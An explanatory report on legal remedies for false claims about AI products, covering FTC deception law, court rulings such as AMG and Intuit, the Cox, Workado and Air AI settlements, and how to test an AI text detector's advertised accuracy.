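# Remedies for False Claims About What AI Can Do

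## False claims about AI and what a remedy must achieve

From 2023 to mid-2024, the American media company Cox Media Group sold small businesses a marketing service called Active Listening. Cox said the service used artificial intelligence to pick up conversations through phones, televisions and smart speakers and find people who were about to buy. According to the *Complaint* of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive selling, the service used no voice data, and Cox was instead reselling email lists from data brokers at a significant markup.

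Regulators and lawyers call false claims about AI "AI washing", after greenwashing, the practice of inventing or exaggerating a product's environmental benefits. A capability claim is any statement, express or implied, about what an AI product does, how well it does it, or whether it contains AI at all. When such a claim is false, an authority or a court can order the seller to stop making it, make the seller tell customers the truth or refund their money, ban the seller from a line of business, or impose a fine. These remedies do different things, and which of them makes sense depends a good deal on how the claim was false.

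### Four kinds of false claim

Sometimes there is no AI at all, as in Cox. Other cases are less clear because the company may have real software that it merely labels as AI. Shareholders of Oddity Tech, a beauty and wellness company, allege that it overstated its AI, which a short seller had described as a basic questionnaire, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Related Securities Suits Will Surge With Market Enthusiasm*. "AI" has no sharp boundary, so the more software a product contains, the harder it is to prove that none of it is AI.

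More often the AI exists but performs worse than the seller claimed. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised that it had been developed on a broad range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had mainly learned to classify academic writing, as DiResta (2026) recounts in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*. The FTC also accused IntelliVision of claiming, without good grounds, that its facial recognition software was free of gender and racial bias.

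A third kind of false claim presents a planned feature as finished. Apple put the words "Available Now" at the top of its web page for Apple Intelligence, the AI features of its iPhones, above a list of features that it released in stages between October 2024 and March 2025. The National Advertising Division (NAD), the American advertising industry's own review body, found that Apple lacked support for the claim when it first made it, according to MacTech's *Apple should discontinue or modify its availability claims* (2025). Apple also withdrew a video of a more personal Siri, its voice assistant. BBB National Programs, the organisation that runs the NAD, reported that Apple disagreed with the findings about features that had since arrived but said it would follow the recommendations. Such a claim can become true when the feature ships, but that does little for someone who bought the phone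 for that feature six months earlier.

Finally, a seller may promise a result that its AI cannot deliver. FBA Machine guaranteed buyers a substantial income from online shops run with AI-powered software, and the FTC put their losses at more than $15 million. Air AI, which sold conversational AI to entrepreneurs and small businesses, allegedly made similar promises about earnings. In such cases, the earnings claim can be false even if the software exists and works.

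A company can make several kinds of false claim about one product. Cox, for example, also promised customers near the client's business but delivered lists from across the country. Sorting claims by kind is still useful because each kind calls for different proof. To expose Cox, an investigator had to find out where the names came from. Testing Workado's claim means running the detector on ordinary prose, and testing FBA Machine's means asking what buyers earned. The kinds also differ in what the buyer is owed. A Cox customer received something wholly unlike what the company described, but a Workado subscriber got a detector that presumably worked on some texts, so it is unclear how much of the price the company should refund.

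*AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) offers a longer list, built by analogy with greenwashing. Its first two types, fictitious AI and overstated ability, match the first two here. The others are vague terminology, token features, concealed limitations, and empty ethics pledges. The list has no separate types for unfinished features or promised earnings, probably because Elsayed is concerned with how companies gain a reputation for innovation. What a buyer paid for and didn't get matters more when choosing a remedy.

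### When a claim is deceptive

Section 5 of the FTC Act outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The agency's working definition of deception comes from a policy statement that the FTC (1983) sent to Congress as a letter, and it has three parts:

1. There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead.
2. It is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably in the circumstances.
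3. It is material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choice or conduct regarding the product.

The first part requires only that a claim be likely to mislead, so the FTC need not show that it actually fooled anyone. None of the three parts requires intent, so a seller who sincerely believes its own advertisement can still deceive. A name can also be a representation, and the FTC counted the name "Active Listening" among Cox's misrepresentations.

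For the second part, the FTC looks at the whole advertisement and the people it targets. A company isn't responsible for every outlandish misreading, such as the FTC's example of a customer who thinks all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But if reasonable people could take a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is responsible for the false one, and accurate fine print may not correct a false headline. Businesses count as consumers when they are the buyers. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) reports that seven of the FTC's eight most recent AI-washing cases as of May 2026 concerned claims made to other businesses. Some of Cox's business customers were wary, as one might expect, but Cox had coached its staff to answer them by naming Google, Samsung and Alexa among its sources of voice data.

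Materiality is usually easy to establish, because the FTC presumes it for express claims and for claims about a product's central characteristics. These include most of what a company would advertise about its AI. In its 1983 statement, the FTC called injury and materiality "different names for the same concept". A finding of deception therefore implies that somebody probably suffered harm, but it doesn't establish who was harmed or how much. Any remedy that returns money requires working that out separately.

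The same statement gives a reason to take AI claims more seriously than most advertising. The FTC is cautious about suing over products that are cheap, frequently bought and easy to judge, because a seller who wants repeat customers has little reason to lie. AI products are often the opposite. Cox, for example, promised clients a weekly list of people who had spoken of needing their service, but a plumber who gets such a list cannot tell whether the names came from a microphone or a data broker.

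### Puffery

The test does not cover puffery, which is praise so vague or so obviously exaggerated that ordinary buyers don't take it seriously. The law does not treat puffery as a statement of fact. A seller who makes an objective claim, meaning one that someone could check and find true or false, must already have evidence for it (lawyers call this substantiation).

Investors sued Upstart, a lending company that uses AI to assess borrowers, over its claims about its model. The federal court held that calling the model a "fairly magical thing" was optimism too vague to verify, but that claiming a "significant advantage" over models based on FICO scores, the standard American credit rating, was specific enough to sue over, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overpromising Gen AI's Abilities Creates a Pitfall for Companies* (2025).

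Companies cannot always defend words like "magical" as puffery. In 1978 the FTC rejected a puffery defence from a company that had called its television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the phrase appeared among grossly exaggerated claims about the antenna and lent them weight. Cox told customers of Active Listening that it could identify buyers from casual conversations in real time, then immediately added, "It may seem like black magic, but it's not-it's AI". By the same reasoning, the black magic line strengthens the factual claim before it.

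Courts are not very consistent in separating puffery from actionable claims. *When AI Puffery Becomes Actionable Securities Fraud* (Polek, 2026) discusses a suit against the software company GitLab, which had told investors that it already had 14 AI features available to customers. That claim looks easy to check, but the court dismissed the case in August 2025, holding that the challenged statements were either puffery or predictions. It also held that the plaintiffs had failed to show falsity or intent, which would have been enough to dismiss the case, so the ruling is weak evidence that numerical claims can be puffery.

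The law treats predictions separately. The Daily Journal reported that a federal court dismissed a suit over Tesla's statements about self-driving partly because many of them concerned the future, and US securities law protects forward-looking statements to investors. Tense therefore matters a great deal for the third kind of claim. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, advises companies that "we are working on" may carry a different risk from "our platform can", because a company needs current evidence for a present-tense claim.

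### Who acts

In the United States, the FTC is the main federal enforcer on behalf of buyers. DLA Piper counted thirteen AI-washing cases between 2024 and May 2026, while Fleischaker counts more than a dozen in 2025 alone, so the total evidently depends on which cases are included. Under the Trump administration, the agency has backed away from treating AI tools as unlawful because someone might misuse them, but DiResta finds that it has continued to pursue false statements about what AI products can do. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) protects investors, and since 2024 it has brought cases against firms that misdescribed their use of AI. State attorneys general enforce their own states' laws on deceptive practices, which apply alongside the FTC Act unless the two actually conflict, as the think tank TechFreedom noted in its *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments*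 (2026). Private plaintiffs also sue. Buyers sued Apple in March 2025 over Apple Intelligence, as Axios reported in *Apple sued for false advertising over Apple Intelligence* (2025), and shareholders filed about 16 AI-related securities class actions that year, about 8% of the federal total by Polek's figures. Abroad, national consumer authorities, including Italy's competition authority, apply their own rules on misleading commercial practices. The NAD can only make recommendations, but regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers read its decisions.

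### Why most cases settle

Few of these accusations go to trial. Cox, Workado, FBA Machine, Air AI and IntelliVision all settled with the FTC, and so did Evolv, which sells AI-powered security screening.

Cox's case shows how little the allegations are tested in a settlement. FTC staff drafted a complaint and gave it to the company. Cox then signed an agreement in which it neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the FTC's *Decision and Order*. The commissioners put the agreement out for 30 days of public comment, which drew two comments, according to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026). They issued the complaint and the final order together on 26 August 2026. No one cross-examined a witness or argued over how the service worked. The FTC says it issues a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that someone has broken the law, which is the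 threshold for starting a case.

Both sides have good reasons to settle this way. The FTC gets money for buyers sooner. According to DLA Piper, when a complaint alleges only a breach of the FTC Act, as the one against Cox did, getting refunds through a contested case takes two successive proceedings. The first has also become riskier. In March 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order against Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, that the FTC had issued in its in-house tribunal. A company that settles gets a known price and avoids a public finding that other plaintiffs could use against it. Cox did accept one exception, that if the FTC ever has to sue to collect the money, including in a bankruptcy, the court must take the alleged facts as true.

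Private suits tend to shrink or end earlier, at the motion to dismiss. Alston & Bird (2025) reviewed nine rulings in AI-related securities cases from 2023 to mid-2025, and in all nine the court granted the defendant's motion at least in part. At that stage the judge decides whether the plaintiffs have alleged enough, and nobody examines the product. *2 AI Washing Rulings Apply Familiar Securities Fraud Rules* (Bongiorno, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) explains that plaintiffs must point to specific, verifiable statements about present conditions and to internal facts from the same time that contradict them. Some suits get further. In 2026 Kathaleen McCormick, the head of Delaware's Court of Chancery, granted partial summary judgment in a fraud case about AI claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026).

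Comparing remedies calls for caution for two reasons. The public knows most of these products only through one side's account, which the other side declined to contest. Settlement terms are also negotiated, so the amount a company pays reflects its finances and its willingness to litigate as well as the harm it did.

### Five results

A remedy for a false capability claim can achieve five things:

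1. The claim stops. This counts in a remedy's favour only if the remedy caused it. Cox had wound down Active Listening by mid-2024, two years before the order bound it.
2. Buyers learn the truth. People who have already bought will go on relying on the product until someone tells them otherwise, and a ban on future advertisements doesn't reach them.
3. Buyers get their money back.
4. The seller does not do it again, with this product or the next one. Lawyers call this specific deterrence.
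5. Other companies hold back. This is general deterrence, and it is the hardest to observe, since the evidence for it would be advertisements that nobody ran.

A remedy can stop a false claim without compensating buyers, explaining to them what went wrong, or deterring other companies. The Air AI settlement bans the company and its operators from selling business opportunities, which is about as firmly as an order can deal with the sales pitch. It also includes an $18 million judgment, but the FTC agreed to suspend most of it because the defendants could not pay, and the operators will hand over $50,000 for their customers, CFO Dive reported. If the $18 million roughly matches what buyers lost, which it may not, they will recover about 28 cents per $100, or $28 for someone who put in $10,000. The ban alone doesn't explain to that buyer why the software never earned what Air AI promised. The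 settlement's effect on other companies depends on whether they notice only the $18 million judgment or also read that the defendants will pay $50,000 and lose that line of business.

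## Which remedies the law allows

The remedies an enforcer can get depend on which law it sues under and whether it files in court or before its own agency. It makes those choices before deciding how much a seller should pay. The same false claim can therefore lead to an order to stop with no payment, a full refund or a large fine. Courts have made these choices harder for the FTC twice in five years.

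### What the FTC can order by itself

The FTC's oldest option is to bring a case in its own tribunal. If the company contests the charges, an administrative law judge, who works for the agency, hears the evidence and writes an initial decision. Either side can appeal that decision to the commissioners, and the company can then go to a federal appeals court (FTC, 2025). If the FTC wins, it issues a cease-and-desist order, which forbids the company to repeat the practice. The order normally takes effect 60 days after the FTC serves it. After that, the FTC can seek a civil penalty for each violation, but it must ask a federal court to impose it.

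The order does not make the company give up money it has already made. A seller that earned $5 million from a false claim keeps it unless the FTC brings a second case.

Most companies settle, and then the order contains whatever the two sides agreed, which can include a payment that the FTC could otherwise have won only after years of litigation. (The commissioners can also undo such an order later, as they did in 2025 for Rytr, an AI writing tool.)

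### AMG and the end of quick refunds

For about forty years the FTC had a faster way to get money. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which Congress added in 1973, lets the agency ask a federal court directly for a permanent injunction, and from the late 1970s the FTC persuaded judges to order refunds along with the injunctions. In fiscal year 2019 it filed 49 complaints in federal court and obtained $723.2 million in redress and disgorgement. It issued only 21 new administrative complaints that year.

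That practice ended with the Supreme Court's decision in *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021). Scott Tucker's companies had made payday loans whose terms appeared to require a borrower of $300 to repay $390, but the loans renewed automatically unless the borrower opted out, and the total could reach $975. A district court ordered Tucker to pay $1.27 billion, and the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the order.

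Justice Breyer gave two main reasons why Section 13(b) does not authorise refunds. First, it provides for injunctions, which deal with future conduct, while refunds make up for past harm. Second, two years after enacting Section 13(b), Congress passed Section 19, which authorises refunds only under certain conditions. Congress would probably not have set those conditions if the FTC could already get the same money without meeting them. The Court said anyone who thought the remaining remedies inadequate should take that up with Congress.

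Section 13(b) still allows injunctions, but only where the FTC has reason to believe that a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. Cooley's *Fifth Circuit Holds FTC Adjudication of Deceptive Advertising Claims Is Unconstitutional* (2026) reads this as ruling out suits over conduct that has wholly ended. So if a seller drops a false AI claim before the FTC sues, the agency may have no remedy under Section 13(b).

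### The two steps of Section 19

Where no specific rule covers the claim, Section 19 sends the FTC through two proceedings. The text, in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, works like this:

1. The FTC wins a final cease-and-desist order against the company in its own tribunal. It must have started that proceeding within three years of the conduct.
2. It then sues in court, no later than a year after the order becomes final. The court has to accept the Commission's findings of fact in most cases. But the FTC must also show that the practice was one that "a reasonable man would have known under the circumstances was dishonest or fraudulent".

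If the FTC wins, the court can grant whatever relief it finds necessary to redress the injury, except punitive damages. It can cancel or rewrite contracts, order refunds and damages, or require a public notice about the deception.

Because of the test in step 2, the most common kind of false AI claim is among the hardest to get refunds for. In these cases, a real product works less well than advertised. Deception requires no intent, but buyers get money back under this route only if the seller should have known it was being dishonest. Cox, whose sales staff were coached, would have had trouble claiming an honest mistake. Workado may not have thought hard enough about its detector's training data, and it is unclear whether a court would call that dishonest.

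### Intuit

The March 2026 ruling for Intuit made step 1 unavailable for advertising cases in one part of the country. Intuit had advertised TurboTax Free Edition as free, although most American taxpayers did not qualify for it. The FTC first sued in California, failed to get a preliminary injunction, and moved the case to its own tribunal, where it won a 20-year order covering anything Intuit might advertise as free.

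The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, threw out the order. Judge Jones (2026), in *Intuit, Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission*, reasoned that a deceptive advertising claim is essentially a claim of fraud or deceit, which courts have heard for centuries, and that the Constitution reserves such claims for courts. She relied on *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), in which the Supreme Court had reached a similar conclusion about securities fraud. The FTC objected that, unlike a plaintiff alleging common-law fraud, it need not prove intent or damage. Jones answered that securities fraud differs from common-law fraud in similar ways, and that the Supreme Court had not thought this mattered.

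The government let the ruling stand. In the Department of Justice's *Intuit, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026), a letter to the Speaker of the House, the Solicitor General said that the decision was narrow and left the FTC free to bring advertising claims in federal court. That is true, but since *AMG* a federal court can grant only an injunction on such a claim. Within the Fifth Circuit, the two rulings together leave the FTC no way to win refunds from an ordinary deceptive advertiser that refuses to settle, unless the advertiser has broken a specific rule or statute.

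The ruling probably matters well beyond the Fifth Circuit's three states. A company can challenge an FTC order in any circuit where it does business or used the disputed practice, and Intuit, a California company, chose the Fifth. A company selling AI software nationwide could presumably do the same. Other appeals courts may disagree with Jones, and Cooley expects a split that the Supreme Court would eventually have to resolve.

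### The Cox case

The Cox settlement shows how the FTC gets money under these constraints. Cox bought the Active Listening service from MindSift, a small New Hampshire firm, and sold it under its own brand. MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, a Wisconsin company, also sold it directly. The sales pitch promised AI eavesdropping and the ability to find people in the area the client chose, such as within ten miles of Orlando, according to PPC Land's *FTC orders Cox Media Group to pay $880,000*. It also said that the people overheard had opted in.

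The clients got the resold email lists instead. According to the FTC, people had "opted in" only by clicking through the terms of service when they installed an app, which the agency does not accept as consent to recording in the home. The agency added that Active Listening would still have broken the law if it had worked as advertised. It also charged MindSift and 1010 Digital Works with giving Cox the sales material that Cox used to mislead clients.

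Under the settlement the FTC announced in May 2026, Cox agreed to pay $880,000 and the other two companies $25,000 each, all of it for Cox's customers. According to PPC Land, the companies' lawyers already held the money in escrow, and the companies had handed over customer records to help the FTC find the buyers. The final orders of 26 August required payment within eight days of taking effect. They also bar all three companies for 20 years from misrepresenting the features of their marketing services, their use of voice data, people's consent to it, or their ability to target an area. The FTC can use any money it cannot return to customers for related relief, such as consumer information, and the rest goes to the Treasury. The FTC's announcement does not give the total that customers paid, so it is hard to say how much of their loss the $930,000 covers.

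Had Cox fought, the FTC would have had trouble getting anything for those customers:

- Cox had wound the service down by mid-2024, so the FTC could not easily have argued for an injunction under Section 13(b), and an injunction would have brought no money anyway.
- The complaint alleged no breach of a specific rule, which left only the two steps of Section 19.
- Had the FTC opened a contested case in May 2026, any sale before May 2023 would already have been too old, at least on a strict reading of the three-year limit. Cox began selling the service in 2023.
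- Appeals take years. The FTC filed its administrative complaint against Intuit in March 2022, and four years later it had no order at all.

Cox could also have tried to appeal to the Fifth Circuit if it did enough business there. But the evidence of dishonesty was strong, and a company with other businesses to protect may not want it presented at a hearing. The settlement became public two months after the *Intuit* ruling, so the FTC evidently still had bargaining power. The orders look safe from the same challenge. Jones distinguished earlier cases in which the Supreme Court had allowed agencies to decide private disputes partly because the parties in them had consented, and Cox consented.

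### When a rule already covers the claim

The FTC can skip the first step of Section 19, an order telling the seller to stop, if the seller has broken one of its rules. The rule already served as a warning. The agency may write a rule against a deceptive practice that it has reason to think is common, after a process that includes hearings. It can then sue violators directly in federal court for refunds, whatever they knew.

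Two FTC rules matter most for AI products. The Business Opportunity Rule covers certain offers to set people up in business, and it requires sellers who promise earnings to have written evidence for those promises. The Telemarketing Sales Rule forbids misrepresentations in sales calls. Together they reach many sellers who promise an income from AI, such as Air AI. No FTC rule specifically covers claims about what an AI product can do, so a vendor that overstates its software's accuracy on its website will usually fall outside these rules.

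Breaking a rule can also bring a civil penalty if the seller knew or should have known that the rule prohibited what it did. The maximum is $53,088 per violation, according to eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025), and it also applies to breaches of an FTC order. Agencies normally raise these amounts for inflation each January, but Vought (2026) told them in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* to keep using the 2025 amounts, because a government shutdown had stopped the Bureau of Labor Statistics from producing the October 2025 price data that the law requires.

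The sum sounds small for a large company, but it multiplies. A hundred violations come to $5.3 million.

The FTC has one more way to fine a company for a first offence. It can send the company a "notice of penalty offenses", informing it that the Commission condemned a practice in an earlier case. If the company then engages in that practice, the FTC can seek the $53,088. The agency has already used these notices for deceptive claims about money-making opportunities, and Cooley expects it to use them more after *Intuit*. The earlier case must have been litigated, so the FTC can't rely on the Cox order or its other AI settlements. *Intuit* also makes new litigated orders harder to obtain.

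### The SEC's powers

The SEC can punish more easily. It can ask a federal court to fine a company for a first violation, and the court can bar an individual from serving as an officer or director of a public company. Since *Jarkesy*, a defendant who contests a fraud penalty can insist on a jury in federal court, but one who settles gives up that right, as Cox gave up its objections when it settled.

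The SEC can also seek disgorgement, which requires the wrongdoer to give up the profits of the violation. In *Liu v. SEC* (2020), the Supreme Court allowed this but held that the award must not exceed the wrongdoer's net profits and should go to the victims. Courts therefore have to subtract legitimate business expenses, although they need not subtract spending that merely served the fraud. In January 2021, Congress wrote disgorgement into the securities laws.

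*Liu* did not settle whether the SEC must also show that investors lost money. The appeals court in New York held that it must, while those in Boston and San Francisco held that it need not. The Supreme Court took up the question in *Sripetch v. SEC*, decided on 4 June 2026. That decision is the starting point for valuing a disgorgement claim, because AI-washing cases often involve no obvious loss. For example, an adviser that falsely says it picks shares with AI may still earn its clients an ordinary return.

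The SEC's remedies protect investors. A customer who bought the product gets nothing from them.

### State law and private suits

State attorneys general are in some ways better placed than the FTC. Most states have their own version of the FTC Act, under which an attorney general can usually ask a court for refunds and penalties in a single case. *AMG* and *Intuit* concern federal powers and don't limit these state laws. In 2022, Intuit agreed to pay $141 million to settle the states' claims over the same TurboTax advertisements, while the FTC's case returned no money. But state laws and enforcement budgets vary.

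Buyers cannot sue under the FTC Act, according to the treatise chapter *Statutory Authority and Laws Enforced*. They have to rely on state consumer law or on ordinary claims such as breach of contract and fraud. A class action lets many buyers with small losses share the cost of one case, which is often the only way to make a $200 loss worth suing over. But the members must show that their claims have enough in common, and many software contracts require individual arbitration. Some state laws protect only people who buy for personal use. Cox's clients were businesses, so in those states they would have had to rely on contract or fraud claims.

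| Route | Stops the claim | Money for people misled | Fine for a first violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC in-house order, contested | Yes | No | No |
| FTC consent order | Yes | Whatever the company agrees to pay | Rarely |
| FTC injunction (Section 13(b)) | Yes, if the conduct is continuing or about to start | No | No |
| FTC suit after an in-house order (Section 19) | The earlier order does this | Yes, if the seller should have seen the dishonesty; blocked for advertising in the Fifth Circuit | No |
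| FTC suit over a broken rule | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the seller knew or should have known |
| SEC suit | Claims to investors only | Disgorged profits, for investors | Yes |
| State attorney general | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Private class action | Sometimes | Yes, for the class | No, though some states multiply damages |

### One claim, three routes

Suppose a fictional company, Callwright, sells an AI telephone agent for $3,000 to people who want to start a business from home. Callwright promises to find them customers and says that a typical buyer earns $8,000 a month. A thousand people buy, paying $3 million in all, and hardly any earn anything. Callwright repeats the earnings figure to investors, who put in $5 million.

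If the FTC sues in federal court under the FTC Act alone, it can get an injunction to stop Callwright from making the claim, but the buyers get no money. If the FTC starts in its own tribunal instead, the buyers might recover up to $3 million under Section 19. That would take years, and the buyers would be paid only if Callwright still had the money and could not get the order thrown out in the Fifth Circuit.

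If the FTC sues under the Business Opportunity Rule, it can ask one court for the injunction, the $3 million in refunds and a fine. If the court counts each sale as a violation, the maximum fine would be a little over $53 million. Callwright could never pay that, so the buyers would get much of what it has left only if the FTC put refunds ahead of the fine.

If the SEC sues, the court can fine Callwright and bar its founder from running a public company. If $4 million of the investors' money went to real salaries and software, disgorgement would come to about $1 million, which would go to the investors.

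The buyers do best under the Business Opportunity Rule, which applies because of the details of Callwright's pitch. If the company had sold the same agent to established plumbing firms and claimed that it answered 95% of calls correctly, the rule would not apply, and the FTC would again be limited to Section 19 or a settlement.

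## Ordering the claim to stop and requiring proof

The Workado case closely resembles Callwright's pitch to the plumbing firms. Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a product that worked to some degree, advertised it as far better than its evidence showed, and broke no specific FTC rule. It settled without paying anything. The FTC got a conduct order, which sets out what a company may no longer claim and what evidence it must have before making similar claims. Nearly every FTC advertising settlement includes such an order, with or without a payment.

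### Workado's 98%

Workado's AI Content Detector coloured each sentence of a text red, orange or green according to how likely it was to be machine-written. Until about 21 June 2024, the company's website advertised accuracy of 98% or 98.3% on text from systems such as ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. Limited use was free, and from September 2023 to August 2024 Workado also sold unlimited use for $49 a month. In one advertisement, the company presented false accusations as a selling point, saying that the tool "will even flag human-written text as AI if it sounds robotic".

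According to the FTC's complaint, Workado's detector used a free model called RoBERTa-academic-detector, which students in Norway had built for an undergraduate thesis. Workado did not train it further. The students had trained it on abstracts of research papers, half written by human researchers and half by ChatGPT, with no text from the other AI systems that Workado named. They then tested the model on academic and non-academic writing and posted the results online. Workado advertised the score for academic writing to marketers. On a mix of human and AI-written non-academic text, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

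The FTC's complaint gives 53.2% as the share of AI-written texts that the model caught, but the agency's press release gave 53% as the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content, and the head of its consumer protection bureau said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". A tool that misses nearly half of AI-written texts may still be right about most human ones. If half of the test texts were human and the 53.2% comes from the same test as the 74.5% overall accuracy, the model correctly identified about 96% of the human texts, because 53.2% and 95.8% average 74.5%. The overall accuracy is still far below the advertised figure. The 53% would matter most to a marketer who wants to catch machine-written copy, while a teacher afraid of accusing an honest student would care most about the 96%.

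### Why the seller needs proof first

The FTC set out the substantiation rule in 1972, in a case against Pfizer over a sunburn treatment. The rule requires a seller to have evidence for a claim before making it. Under the rule, the agency can win by showing either that a claim is false or that the seller had no reasonable basis for it when making it, even if the claim later turns out to be true. The Workado complaint alleges both in the alternative.

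Proving that the company lacked evidence is especially useful for AI products, because the agency can ask to see the evidence. If it instead tries to prove that a detector is less accurate than advertised, it may have to collect texts, run the tool and defend its choice of test against the company's experts. The FTC took its accuracy figures for Workado from the students' published results, so it didn't have to run its own tests.

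How much evidence a seller needs depends on the claim. A 1984 FTC policy statement lists factors that include the type of product, the harm if the claim is false, the cost of testing, and how much proof experts in the field would think reasonable. A seller who refers to a particular kind of proof, as in "tests show", must have at least that proof. A figure like 98.3% implies that somebody measured it, and in this case somebody had, but on the wrong kind of text.

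Workado therefore already had to hold proof before the FTC acted, and the order mostly restates that duty. However, the FTC could not have fined Workado for the original claim, whereas it can seek civil penalties if the company breaks the order. The order also requires Workado to keep records, so a missing file is itself a violation, and the FTC can act on it without first establishing how accurate the detector is.

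### What the Workado order requires

The FTC issued the order on 21 August 2025. Under its main clause, Workado "must not make any representation expressly or by implication" about how well a covered product detects AI-made content, unless the claim is not misleading and the company has and relies on evidence that it is true. That evidence must be "competent and reliable" and "sufficient in quality, quantity, and timeliness".

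The order defines evidence as tests, analyses, research, studies or other evidence based on professional expertise in the area. Qualified people must have produced and evaluated it objectively, using methods "generally accepted in the profession to yield accurate and reliable results". Where professionals in the field would expect scientific evidence, the company needs tests, analyses, research or studies, and "other evidence" is not enough. "Rely upon" means that the evidence must be the actual basis for the claim, so a favourable study that turns up afterwards doesn't help.

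Two other phrases in the order address what Workado did. Workado must judge its evidence in light of all the relevant and reliable evidence, so it can't pick the one good score from a page that also reports bad ones. LexBlog describes a similar dispute over shoes with a special sole. The sellers' study allegedly left out many people who had worn the shoes and counted some who had stopped wearing them. Workado must also have sufficient evidence both when it first makes a claim and "each time such representation is made thereafter". A 2025 test may be good enough for an advertisement that year but too old for the same advertisement two years later.

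The rest of the order is about checking. Workado must:

- keep the data and documents behind any test it relies on, along with any evidence that casts doubt on the claim, including customer complaints;
- keep a copy of each different advertisement that makes a covered claim;
- give the order to its managers and to the staff responsible for the conduct it covers;
- send the FTC a sworn compliance report after one year and then annually for three more years;
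- report any sale, merger or new subsidiary that might affect its duties within 14 days.

The FTC can demand further records with ten days' notice, and its staff may pose as customers. Workado must also email its subscribers about the settlement, a remedy aimed at buyers' beliefs rather than future advertisements.

The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), a notice inviting public comment on a draft order, described a provision that would have required Workado to post a description of its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. The order that the FTC issued has no such provision, although its definitions still refer to one by title, presumably because the reference was left over from an earlier draft. The provision would have let customers, journalists and competitors check the proof, but without it the FTC is the only outsider entitled to see the evidence.

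EPIC (2025), a privacy organisation, supported the order but wanted Workado to submit its detector to independent testers, and so did the Center for AI and Digital Policy. The FTC replied that a company's evidence could include independent testing but that the order was adequate without requiring it. Cost is the usual objection to such requirements, but the FTC's refusal is hard to justify on cost alone. *You Settled With the FTC; Now Comes a 20-Year Consent Decree* (Bridegan and Karman, 2026) reports that third-party assessments are generally considered the costliest part of FTC orders, but those assessments usually examine a whole privacy or security programme. Testing a text detector takes a few thousand texts of known origin and an afternoon of computing.

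The order lasts 20 years, until August 2045, and longer if the government sues over a breach in the meantime. Federal court orders never expire. Lawyers who defend companies object to 20-year orders. Bloomberg Law's *The FTC’s 20-Year-Consent-Order Policy Is Burdensome and Unfair* (2026) argues that they hamper legitimate business, and points out that the FTC has kept the policy since 1995 while other agencies use much shorter terms. The objection has some force for AI, since a text detector from 2023 will be obsolete by 2045. But the ban adds little expense for an honest company, because it forbids what the law already forbids. Checking compliance costs more, and Workado's scheduled reports end in 2029, sixteen years before the ban does.

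### What proof of an AI claim contains

The order doesn't set a pass mark or specify a particular test. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) concluded that the standards for AI performance claims were still developing and would probably require information about how the company trained and tested the model. The order's list of required records partly fills this gap, because it resembles a description of a proper test. Workado has to document where its test data came from, why it chose its metrics, how it kept training texts out of the test set, and why the data suits the expected uses.

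Applied to a claim such as "98% accurate", that means a file with five things in it:

1. A test set that matches real use. For Workado this means marketing copy of the length that customers submit, with AI-written examples from every system that the advertisement names.
2. The exact version of the model, along with its settings. A detector's error rates change if the company moves the score at which it labels a text AI-written.
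3. Each type of error separately. Missing an AI-written text and accusing a human writer are different mistakes, and they harm different people.
4. The conditions of the test, such as whether someone had edited the AI-written texts before the detector saw them.
5. The date of the test, and a new test after each update. A detector also needs retesting when other companies release new AI models, since the text that it has to recognise changes even if the detector doesn't.

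The size of the test matters too. If a detector gets 53% of 500 texts right, the standard error is the square root of 0.53 × 0.47 ÷ 500, or about 2.2 percentage points. Doubling that gives a margin of about 4 points either way, so the detector's true accuracy on texts of that kind is probably between 49% and 57%. Because that range includes 50%, an investigator can't conclude that the tool beats a coin toss, but can say with near certainty that its accuracy is nowhere near 98%. Narrowing the margin to 1 point would take about 9,600 texts. A few hundred texts may therefore be enough to disprove an exaggerated claim, but a seller who wants to advertise a precise figure needs thousands.

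The margin of error accounts only for chance in which texts were sampled. If the 500 texts are the wrong kind for testing the claim, a larger sample of the same kind gives a more precise result but still doesn't test the claim.

Even a true accuracy figure can mislead, because the value of an accusation depends on how many texts are AI-written in the first place. Take a detector that is right 98% of the time on AI text and 98% of the time on human text. A university runs 10,000 essays through it, of which 5% are AI-written:

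| | Detector flags it | Detector clears it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 490 | 10 | 500 |
| Human-written | 190 | 9,310 | 9,500 |
| Total | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

The detector flags 680 essays as AI-written, but students wrote 190 of them (about 28%) themselves. If half of all the essays had been AI-written, only 2% of the flags would have been wrong. This kind of table is called a confusion matrix, and it is one of the analyses that the Workado order requires the company to keep.

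By the estimates above, the Norwegian students' model catches 53.2% of AI texts and wrongly flags about 4% of human texts. At those rates, the same 10,000 essays would lead to about 266 correct accusations and 399 false ones, so about 60% of the accused would be innocent. Overall accuracy would still be about 94%, and a tool that cleared every essay without reading it would score 95%. A company could truthfully advertise either number. An order that required only a true figure would allow either claim, so it is important that the order also require claims not to be misleading.

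### IntelliVision and accessiBe

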